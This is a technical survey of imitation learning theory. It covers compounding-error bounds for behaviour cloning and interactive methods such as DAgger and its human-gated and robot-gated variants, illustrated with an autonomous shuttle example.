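*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes its own previous action as an input. Drivers usually keep doing what they were just doing, so the previous action is an excellent predictor of the next one. Suppose the shuttle driver accelerates, brakes once for a stop sign and then accelerates again, which makes two changes in 1,000 decisions. A policy that always repeats the previous action differs from the recording only at those two steps, an error rate of 0.2%. On the road, the same policy starts by accelerating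 and never brakes. In the recordings, the previous action is always the driver's, so the policy gets a correct input again right after each mistake, but on the road it gets its own mistaken action as input and repeats it.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the length of the run. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, so a run of $T$ steps costs at most $T$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that, in the state the driver is in at step $t$, the learned policy picks a different action from the driver. If $\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the run, and $J$ counts costs as negative rewards, then

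$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

The proof is short if the driver always takes the same action in the same state. Imagine that the driver and the policy make the same trip side by side, with the same chance events. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same state. They can separate for the first time at step $t$ only if the policy disagrees with the driver in the driver's own state at that step, which has probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on we assume the worst: the policy pays 1 at every remaining step, including step $t$, and the driver pays nothing. Adding up the steps gives

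$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

The proof assumes the maximum cost after the first mistake, regardless of what happens. The bound therefore covers states that no demonstration visited, including the drop.

Suppose a trip has $T = 1{,}000$ steps and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, or one wrong action in 10,000. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the chance of at least one error in a trip is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. The bound on the extra cost is $1{,}000^2 \times 0.0001 = 100$ units, out of a possible 1,000.

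If the loss counts only catastrophes, it is at most 1 per trip, so the same proof gives a bound of $T\varepsilon$ instead of $T^2\varepsilon$. For the shuttle this bound is 0.1, which allows 10,000 catastrophes in the fleet's 100,000 trips. To lower the limit to ten, the policy would have to disagree with the driver on at most one step in ten million.

### When the bound is tight

If errors are spread evenly over the trip, the true extra cost is lower than 100 even if the policy never recovers. Rajaraman and colleagues give this cost as a sum over the step $t$ at which the first error occurs. That error has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. For the shuttle, the sum is about 48 units. The bound is about twice as large because it treats every error as if it came at the start.

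A policy can incur the full extra cost of 100. Suppose it errs at the first step on 10% of trips and never errs in the states the driver visits later. Its average error rate over the 1,000 steps is still 0.0001. If a wrong first action ruins the whole trip, the expected extra cost is $0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100$. So the bound is tight when mistakes come early and the policy can't repair them. If the driver could take over after a mistake and lose only a little, the bound is much too pessimistic, which is the idea behind the recoverability bound for DAgger.

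Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a single demonstration is enough for behaviour cloning to perfectly solve the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound is tight. The example therefore establishes how badly a policy with a given error rate can perform, but not that a sensible learner would end up with such a policy.

### More demonstrations, fewer unrecorded states

To find out what a learner can achieve with $N$ demonstrations, Rajaraman and colleagues study problems with a finite set of states $S$. As we saw for their learner that copies the driver in recorded states, the chance of being in an unrecorded state at any given step is at most of order $|S|/N$. Using this as the error rate in the quadratic bound gives an expected loss of order

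$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this order on every problem. Their proof uses problems with many states so rare that the demonstrations miss some of them. In each state, the expert's action keeps the run going, and any other action leads to a bad state that gives no reward for the rest of the run. A learner has to guess in the states the demonstrations missed. The result holds even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert about the states it visits, because it will still miss some rare states.

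For a learner that knows the transition probabilities, Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm that copies the driver in recorded states. Elsewhere, it uses the model to choose actions that make its visits to states resemble the driver's recorded visits. Its loss is at most of order

$$\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}},\ \frac{|S|\,T^{3/2}}{N}\right\}.$$

Suppose the route has 100 distinguishable states and the company will accept a loss of 10 units out of 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, plain cloning needs about 10 million trips, and the algorithm with the model needs about 316,000. On the hardest problems, even a learner with a perfect model needs about 10,000.

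### A bound that does not grow with the length of the run

In Rajaraman and colleagues' hard problems, the driver may follow a different rule at each step, so learning what the driver does at step 5 gives no information about step 6. Most real policies use one rule throughout. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this can remove the compounding from the bound. They assume that the driver is deterministic and that the learner chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the driver's. Training minimises the usual penalty $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, known as log loss. If the total reward of a run always lies in a range of width $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

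$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The number of steps $T$ doesn't appear explicitly in the bound, although it can enter through $R$ or $|\Pi|$. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If the class also allows a separate rule for every step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ too, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

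When every policy in the class is deterministic, a union bound shows why the compounding disappears. Let $q$ be the probability that a candidate policy disagrees with the driver at least once during a single trip by the driver. The chance that $N$ independent trips contain no disagreement is $(1-q)^N \le e^{-qN}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ candidates, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits all the recordings has $q$ below $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. The driver's own policy always fits them, so the learner can always find such a candidate.

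When the policy drives, its trip up to the first disagreement is one that the driver could have made. The probability that it ever disagrees on its own trips is therefore also $q$, and a trip with a disagreement loses at most $R$. Foster and colleagues use the same symmetry between the driver's trips and the policy's. They use log loss to extend the argument to classes whose policies give probabilities, but with a larger constant.

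### The limit on catastrophes that follows

The next step is a derivation from their theorem, not a result that Foster and colleagues state. Give a trip a reward of −1 if a catastrophe occurs and 0 otherwise, so that $R = 1$. The difference in expected return is then the difference in the probability of a catastrophe:

$$P_{\hat\pi}(\text{catastrophe}) - P_{\pi_E}(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{8\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

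The learner never sees the reward, and the theorem holds for every reward with this range, so the limit applies even to hazards that appear in none of the recordings. It covers the pedestrian and also the drop, since a policy can reach the drop only by first doing something the driver would not have done. Such bounds therefore do constrain the risk from deviation hazards in particular, contrary to the claim that they "say nothing".

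The limit is weak, however. With 1,000 trips, a class of one million policies and $\delta = 0.05$, it is

$$\frac{8 \times \ln(40{,}000{,}000)}{1{,}000} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14,000 extra catastrophes in 100,000 trips. If every policy in the class is deterministic, the shorter argument gives 0.017, or about 1,700. Both numbers are above the minimum of 0.003 from the two-worlds argument, as they must be. Because the limit shrinks only in proportion to $1/N$, Foster and colleagues' formula needs about 1.4 million trips to bring it down to ten catastrophes in 100,000 trips.

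Realistic policy classes also contain far more than a million policies. A network with one million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ policies. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the formula needs about 177 million trips before the limit on the probability falls below 1. Some bounds use a finer measure of a class than the number of policies in it. For policies that depend on $d$ parameters through a weighted sum of features, Foster and colleagues get a bound of order $Rd/N$, up to logarithmic factors, but this still requires more trips than there are parameters.

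A bound from a test on fresh recordings does not depend on the size of the policy class. Suppose that after training, the company records 1,000 more trips by the driver and finds that a deterministic policy would have chosen the driver's action at every step. The rule of three then puts $q$ below 0.003 at 95% confidence, so by the symmetry above, the policy departs from the driver's behaviour on fewer than 0.3% of its own trips. Few policies would pass this test, because it requires agreement on all one million decisions.

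### A driver outside the class, and a driver who slips

The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the class contains the driver's policy. A class of camera-based policies may fail this condition because the driver can see something that the camera can't. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the driver at a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ of steps, Foster and colleagues' general bound for cloning that counts wrong actions includes an extra term of order $RT\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$. For the shuttle with $\varepsilon_{\text{class}} = 0.0001$, this term adds about 0.1 to the bound on catastrophe probability, and more data doesn't reduce it.

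Their experiments met the condition by design, because the learner had the same network architecture as the expert. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider, the gap in average reward did not grow with the length of the run. The gap did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. Longer sequences in that task needed a more complex expert, so the policy class had to be larger. These experiments measured average reward and did not test the limit on catastrophes.

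If the driver sometimes chooses at random between actions, the bound generally shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the $1/\sqrt{N}$ term depends on the variance of the driver's return, and for the catastrophe reward this variance is zero if the driver never has a catastrophe. The bound then shrinks at the faster rate again, up to a factor of $\ln N$. Random variation in the driver's speed or lane position therefore doesn't weaken the bound on catastrophes much, provided it never causes a catastrophe.

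The result changes if the company wants to do better than its recorded driver. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator who follows a good policy but slips with probability $\eta$ at each step, taking an action from some other distribution. The learner must match the good policy without the slips. They prove that the number of recordings needed grows roughly like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, even if the learner knows how often and in what way the demonstrator slips. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $T = 1{,}000$, this factor is about 23,000, because only about one trip in 23,000 contains no slip. With $\eta = 0.001$, it is about 2.7.

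Sriraman and colleagues also show that asking the noisy demonstrator for advice during training reduces the growth to a polynomial in $T$. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds, since it compares the learned policy with the driver as recorded, including the driver's slips.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

So far, a policy has counted as correct only if it chooses exactly the driver's action. This is reasonable for a choice between braking and accelerating, but a learned policy will almost never output exactly the driver's steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about $1/N$ and still be exactly right almost nowhere. The disagreement probability $q$ is then 1, so a bound based on it is useless.

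One might hope that small steering errors do little harm in a system that settles down by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues consider exponentially stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step after an initial transient. They assume that the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and that the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, there are problems where every learner that returns a simple policy has an error of at least order

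$$1.05^{\,T}\varepsilon$$

when it acts, up to a ceiling. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's states. A simple policy is one that responds smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state. Ignoring constants, an error of one millionth reaches order 1 after about 283 steps.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. Each is stable both when left alone and under its own expert, but each expert's policy would destabilise the other system. In one version of the construction, a learner that matches the demonstrations still has to choose a number $a$, its response to a sideways deviation that never appears in them. Each step multiplies the deviation by $1.5 + a$ in one system and by $a - 0.875$ in the other. These factors differ by 2.375, so for any $a$, at least one has an absolute value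 of 1.1875 or more. After 100 steps, the deviation in that system has grown by a factor of at least 29 million.

As in the two-worlds argument, the learner can't determine from the recordings which system it is in. Here, though, it lacks information about how to correct a small deviation rather than about what lies beyond an edge. A learner that knew the dynamics could prevent the exponential growth by choosing only policies that keep the system stable. In a simulation based on this construction, error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while performance in actual runs got worse. Random control signals did better than the learned policies because the system settles down unless the controller responds to deviations in the wrong way.

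### Acting in chunks

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, known as a chunk, and carry out several of them before looking at the state again. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, this practice prevented the exponential growth of errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable on its own, a disturbance dies away while the policy isn't reacting to it. They prove that, with long enough chunks, the squared error of the whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, regardless of the run's length. The guarantee requires the policy to execute the chunk, so it doesn't cover policies that predict several actions and use only the first.

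Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position, but a shuttle that receives raw steering commands does not. If its steering is slightly off and nothing corrects it, the shuttle moves further and further from its lane. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) checks the condition state by state. It disturbs one action by about as much as the trained policy typically errs, replays the rest of the recorded actions unchanged, and measures whether the disturbed and undisturbed runs move apart.

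Stability probably does not fully explain why chunks succeed. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compare chunks with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from $k$ steps earlier. For smooth deterministic systems, they show that errors can grow by a factor of $2^T$ when a policy reacts to the current state, but by at most a factor of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$ when it is chunked or delayed. For $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, these factors are about $10^{30}$ and $2.6 \times 10^{10}$. The older observation helps because the run had drifted less by then. This result requires the policy to predict the expert's later actions accurately from that observation.

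On Libero-90, which consists of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded in 68.9% of runs, the chunked one in 89.2% and the delayed one in 94.0%. On a harder task of assembling and hanging a tool, the rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of chunks to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations.

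Both methods make a robot slower to react. A shuttle moving at 20 km/h and taking ten actions per second travels about 4.4 metres during a chunk of eight actions. If a pedestrian steps out just after the chunk begins, the shuttle doesn't respond until the chunk ends. So a method that reduces drift towards the drop can increase the danger to the pedestrian.

### Random policies and rounded actions

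A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages, so its randomness can depend on the state. It also did better than standard cloning in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation. To show how such randomness can help, they use a system whose state is a single number $x$. Each step multiplies $x$ by a constant, either 1.1 or −1.1, and then adds the policy's action. The policy isn't given the constant's sign. Any fixed response proportional to $x$ makes the deviation grow under at least one of the two signs.

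A policy that tosses a coin at each step between adding $1.1x$ and subtracting $1.1x$ cancels the deviation half the time and otherwise multiplies its size by 2.2. If the deviation starts at one millionth, then after 18 steps it is about 1.5 in one of about 262,000 runs and zero in the rest. If a deviation of 1 takes the shuttle over the edge, that rare run is the one that matters, but a guarantee on the average hides it because the average deviation stays small.

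Another option is to round continuous actions to a finite set, so that log loss applies again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the loss from rounding grows only polynomially with $T$, provided the system is stable and nearby states lead to similar probabilities over the rounded actions. The second condition can fail even if the driver's original actions change smoothly. Collecting more trips reduces the statistical error but not the rounding error. Dividing each action's range into small intervals is safer than a learned rounding scheme, which can be accurate on the driver's states and still violate the condition on nearby states.

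### Unstable systems and spread-out data

If the system is unstable without control, changing the policy is not enough to prevent compounding errors in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems where the error of every offline method grows like $2^T$ up to a ceiling, even if the policy is random, abrupt or able to remember the whole run. The expert keeps the system stable, so its recordings don't contain the information the learner needs. The construction requires the state to have enough dimensions, and a particular unstable system may be much easier.

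Demonstrations that include small deviations from the expert's usual path can limit compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert and learner are both smooth and the expert's states are sufficiently spread out at every step after the first. With that spread, the recordings include the expert's responses to small deviations in every direction. Zhang and colleagues get a similar benefit by adding noise to some of the expert's actions during execution but recording the actions the expert intended, so the data contain recoveries from small disturbances. They keep some trips without noise because a learner trained only on disturbed trips can miss details of the undisturbed path. ALVINN's shifted camera images also provided examples of recovery, without moving the van.

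For the shuttle, noise of this kind would provide examples of returning to the lane from perhaps 20 centimetres away. It would not provide examples of recovering with one wheel over the edge, and no company would add enough noise to put the shuttle there. Training on the smaller corrections protects the shuttle by keeping it close to the driver's path, so that it never has to make the larger recovery.

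### When the shift is harmless

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. To focus on covariate shift, they assume unlimited data.

- **Easy:** the class contains the driver's policy. With enough data, the error on the driver's states goes to zero and so does the extra cost.
- **Goldilocks:** the class does not contain the driver's policy, but the driver sometimes visits every state that the learner visits. No state is more than $C$ times as probable under the learner as under the driver.
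- **Hard:** the class does not contain the driver's policy, and the learner reaches states that the driver never visits. No finite $C$ exists, and an extra cost of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert.

In the Goldilocks regime, they bound the extra cost of plain cloning by

$$\min\{T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon\},$$

where $u$ is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the driver acts from then on. With $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $C = 10$ and $u = 1$, this is 1 unit instead of 100. If one wrong action can ruin the whole trip, $u$ is about 1,000 and the bound returns to 100. Spencer and colleagues also propose using a simulator to find out which states the learner visits and giving the matching recorded states more weight in training. This can remove the factor $C$, but it can't create recordings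 of states that the driver never reached.

They found that plain cloning did very well on the standard benchmarks of the time, which they place in the easy regime. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that cloning will work for a camera-based shuttle whose network can't reproduce the driver exactly.

The drop is in the hard regime because the driver never goes near it. For the pedestrian, the shift can be negligible, because a shuttle that drives past the van as the driver does meets pedestrians at the same rate, and $C$ for those states is close to 1. But these encounters make up only about one step in a million, since they happen on one trip in 10,000 and last ten of its 1,000 steps. A policy that gets all of those steps wrong and everything else right has an average error of 0.000001, a hundredth of the $\varepsilon$ used above. It would hit every pedestrian who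 stepped out and still satisfy every bound in this section that allows an error rate of 0.0001.

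## Correction by the expert during training: DAgger and its variants

A driver who never leaves the lane provides no examples of returning to it. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects such examples by letting the partly trained policy drive and asking the expert for the right action in the states the policy reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced the algorithm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and proved that the harm from the policy's mistakes then depends on how well the expert could recover from them.

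### The loop

For the shuttle, DAgger would work like this:

1. The human driver makes some trips, and the company trains a first policy on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learned policy drives the next batch of trips.
3. The human driver labels every state on those trips with the action a good driver would take there.
4. The company adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
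5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The company keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the basic version, the labels don't affect the trip during which the driver gives them. If the shuttle drifts towards the verge, the driver labels that position with a turn back to the lane, but the shuttle keeps drifting. The data therefore include corrections from the positions that this policy gets into.

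Ross and colleagues also allow the expert and the policy to share control of the vehicle. At each step, one of them is chosen at random, and the expert's probability of being chosen falls from round to round. This stops the poor early policies from filling the data with states that later policies never reach.

### A bound that depends on repair

The quadratic bound for cloning measures the error rate on the driver's trips. In this section, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the policy's own trips, meaning the average probability per step that it picks a different action from the driver. The other quantity in the bound is $u$, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the driver acts from then on, which researchers call recoverability. Written out in full, following the definition that Foster and colleagues give, it is

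$$u = \max_{s,a,t}\Big[Q_t^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q_t^{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big],$$

where $Q_t^{\pi_E}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then letting the driver finish the trip. Ross and colleagues need the maximum only over states that the learned policy can reach. They prove that

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

To see why, suppose the policy drives the first $t$ steps of a trip and the driver takes over for the rest. At $t = 0$ the driver makes the whole trip, and at $t = T$ the policy does. A trip with the handover after $t-1$ steps and one with the handover after $t$ steps are the same until step $t$, where the driver acts in the first and the policy in the second. The driver handles every later step in both. Their returns can differ only if the policy picks a different action from the driver at step $t$, and then by at most $u$.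 If the policy does so with probability $\varepsilon_t$, the $T$ differences add up to at most $u\sum_t \varepsilon_t = uT\varepsilon$.

With $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1 units. The quadratic bound gave 100 units for the same error rate on the driver's trips.

It remains to find a policy with a small error rate on its own trips. This is difficult because changing the policy also changes the states on which we measure its error. Ross and colleagues treat each round as one step of an online learning problem, in which the algorithm picks a policy and then faces a new set of states. DAgger always picks the policy that does best on all the data so far. If the training loss is strongly convex, the average error of its policies over $K$ rounds exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight by an amount that shrinks roughly like $1/K$. At least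 one of the $K$ policies must be as good as the average. After about $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, some policy therefore satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon_K + O(1),$$

where $\varepsilon_K$ is the error of the best single policy in hindsight and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$.

This version assumes unlimited trips in every round. With only a few trips per round, the theorem requires on the order of $u^2T^2\ln(1/\delta)$ rounds. For the shuttle with $u = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 3 million rounds, ignoring constants. The training loss of a neural network is also not convex in its parameters. In practice, the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method should help than for certifying any particular policy.

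### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a linear controller used a 25 by 19 pixel image to steer a kart round a track that floats in space. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 states, labelled by a human expert. With a policy cloned from the expert's laps, the kart kept falling off, and adding more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. SMILe, an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell, produced a policy that fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy with which the kart never fell.

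In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the learner saw only features of the image. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 labelled states each, DAgger's policy travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 when the expert kept part of the control in early rounds. A policy trained only by behavioural cloning often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those positions, and later policies learned to jump free.

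The shuttle's ordinary drift is the same kind of problem. If its steering pulls slightly to the right, it would learn from a few rounds of labels to return from 20 or 50 centimetres off course. It would then get near the edge less often, which also makes it less likely to go over the drop.

But failures in both games have no lasting effect. The racing game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, and after Mario dies the next stage begins as usual, so the learner could fail as often as its training required.

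### When the driver could not have saved the trip

One wrong turn of the wheel in the middle of the lane does little harm if the driver then takes over, so $u$ is small there, but the same action at the very edge of the drop can end the trip. Because $u$ is a maximum, one such place sets its value for the whole route if the policy has any chance of reaching it. If a fall near the start loses all 1,000 remaining units, then $u = 1{,}000$ and the bound is $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 100$ units, the same as for cloning. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that $u$ can be of order $T$ and that the advantage over supervised learning then disappears.

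DAgger's bound still has no advantage over cloning's if we count only catastrophes. The loss on a trip is then at most 1, and one fatal action causes all of it, so $u = 1$. The bound on the probability of a catastrophe is $T\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same as in the argument for cloning. In general, DAgger's bound is better only to the extent that the worst single mistake adds less loss than a whole ruined trip.

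The bound could be tighter, because the sum in the proof is exact until the last step, which replaces the cost of each mistake with the maximum. A policy whose mistakes all occur in the middle of the lane has a small extra cost, whatever $u$ is. But to calculate the tighter bound, the company would have to know the cost of each mistake, and the driver's labels record only the right action, not the consequences of any other.

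The additive constant is also a problem. It applies to each trip, and the loss per trip on the catastrophe scale is at most 1, so a bound with a constant of order 1 allows a catastrophe on every trip. More rounds shrink the constant, but reducing it to 0.0001 with $u = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$ would take about 10 million rounds, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

There is also the harm done in training. The label for a state near the edge exists only if the shuttle has been there. Suppose the first learned policy goes over the drop on 2% of its trips. In a round of 50 trips, the chance of at least one fall is

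$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

An expert's label is useless once the shuttle is in mid-air. The useful labels are those from just before the fall, but in the basic version of DAgger the shuttle would continue on its course without following them.

### The pedestrian is as rare as before

Letting the learned policy drive during training, as DAgger does, does not change how often a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. If the company runs 20 rounds of 50 trips, those 1,000 trips are as likely to miss the pedestrian as 1,000 trips by the human driver. In about nine cases out of ten, the finished policy will therefore have been trained without a label for this situation.

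If a pedestrian steps out during training, the learned policy is in control. The driver's label, "brake", goes into the data set but doesn't stop the shuttle. A company would put a safety driver on board, but that already departs from the original algorithm.

This hazard is as hard to see in the error rate as it was for cloning, since a policy that is wrong only when it should brake for the pedestrian has an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million. Even if the company knew this number exactly, $uT\varepsilon$ with $u = 1$ would limit the probability of a catastrophe only to 0.001, ten times the true value. To exclude such a policy, the company would need an error rate well below one in a million, and would have to measure it on trips that include pedestrians.

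### Letting the human take the wheel

Labelling actions without being in control is dangerous, and people also find it hard. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that drivers rely on feeling the vehicle respond. When their steering has no effect, or only takes effect now and then, drivers feel that the controls are lagging and may overcorrect. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) similarly describes how constant switching between human and policy can make a system oscillate.

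In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes full control, brings the vehicle back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the actions during these recoveries go into the data set.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars in both lanes. They first cloned a policy from 10,000 labelled states, then ran five rounds of training that each added at most 2,000 more. They also tested the method on a real car driving among simulated obstacles, with a safety driver. Over 5,000 recorded steps for each method, cloning had one collision and six road departures, ordinary DAgger had one collision and one departure, and HG-DAgger had neither. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. By the rule of three, a kilometre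 without a collision is consistent with a rate of up to about three collisions per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into these figures.

The method also measures doubt. The policy consists of several neural networks trained on the same task, and doubt is high when their outputs disagree. Kelly and colleagues recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of those values to get a threshold. In simulation, the car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in a state with doubt below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started above. The measure therefore helps identify dangerous states, but 0.6 collisions per kilometre is still far from safe. Raising the threshold by a fairly small factor caused dangerous areas to be marked as safe.

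All of this depends on the expert noticing danger in time. Kelly and colleagues state that the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation. The shuttle's driver brakes in time when driving, but may react more slowly when supervising a policy that has been right for thousands of trips.

### Letting the machine ask

Continuous supervision also takes a lot of the expert's time, especially when one person supervises several machines. Robot-gated methods therefore use a program to determine when to call the expert. They differ mainly in what that program measures.

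*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the policy's action is far from the expert's. If it predicts a large error, the expert drives, and only these flagged states are added to the data set. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger. But its safety depends on a good predictor, and Zhang and Cho's version measures error only in steering, not braking. Even a perfect predictor of this kind would classify a shuttle as safe if it steered correctly but failed to brake for the pedestrian.

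Kelly and colleagues describe EnsembleDAgger as letting the policy act only when the networks in an ensemble roughly agree. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) applies the same idea to diffusion policies and uses the policy's own training loss to detect unfamiliar states.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that unfamiliarity should not be the only reason for a robot to ask for help. Moving a fork towards a person's mouth may be a familiar action, but it needs precision every time. Their gate therefore calls for help if either novelty or risk is high. Novelty is the disagreement within an ensemble, and risk is one minus the estimated (discounted) probability that the robot will complete the task. The user sets a target rate for asking for help, such as 1% of steps, and the method chooses the novelty and risk thresholds to match it.

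They tested the gates on a simulated robot that has to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Each finished policy then worked both alone and with a person available to help:

| Method | What triggers a handover | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | no handovers | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | predicted error | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | predicted error, with longer takeovers | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
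| HG-DAgger | the person's judgement | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes without human help from 73 to 49 of 100 runs. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable round four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs, against 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behavior cloning. In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. They completed an average of 9.2 insertions with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, which required them to watch all three robots themselves.

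The last column of the table matters most for safety. With LazyDAgger, the robot failed in 9 of 20 runs even though a person was ready to help. The person's help was enough in every run with HG-DAgger, so LazyDAgger's gate probably did not trigger a request for help at the right moments. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 runs, which is encouraging but still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

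### When the gate is confident and wrong

Suppose the shuttle's policy consists of five networks trained on the same million pairs, and none of those pairs includes a pedestrian stepping out. All five networks may respond to the clear road beyond the pedestrian and choose to drive on. Their disagreement is then low, so the gate doesn't call the driver and collects no label. The policy doesn't improve in this state because the gate relies on the outputs of the same networks that are wrong.

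A learned risk estimate has a similar weakness. Hoque and colleagues note that it can be trusted only near its training states, which is why their gate requests help in any novel state, regardless of estimated risk. If the novelty measure doesn't flag the pedestrian as new, the gate relies on a risk estimate trained without any pedestrians. The thresholds don't correct for this, because the method sets them from the states the robot has already visited and the amount of help the user wants to give, not from the harm that a missed request for help could cause.

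Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, address confident mistakes directly. Their robot shows the teacher its planned action when it is uncertain, and the teacher approves or corrects it. The gate aims for a chosen sensitivity, the share of wrong plans that lead to a question. The robot also asks at random with probability $p$, even when it is confident. If the uncertainty threshold alone catches a share $\sigma_0$ of the wrong plans, the total is

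$$\sigma = \sigma_0 + p\,(1-\sigma_0).$$

Luijkx and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.2$ in their simulated picking and packing tasks, so the threshold itself had to catch 87.5%. The gate stayed close to the target in simulation and on a real robot that learned from 150 demonstrations to insert coloured bolts into a model engine.

At a sensitivity of 0.9, the robot still carries out one in ten of its wrong plans without asking. That may be acceptable for a misplaced bolt. The method also estimates sensitivity from recent mistakes that the teacher has identified, and it needs at least 15 of them in these experiments. A hazard that has not yet occurred provides none, so a gate could meet its overall target and still miss every mistake involving a pedestrian. Random questions would catch a fifth of such mistakes if there were time to ask, but a shuttle can't wait for approval while someone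 steps into the road. Luijkx and colleagues designed the method for decisions such as which bolt to pick up, where the robot can pause.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

The danger during training comes from letting an unfinished policy act. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by keeping the expert in charge and adding noise to the expert's controls, so the recordings include corrections of small disturbances. It alternates between collecting noisy demonstrations and training a policy, and after each round it adjusts the noise to resemble the policy's errors.

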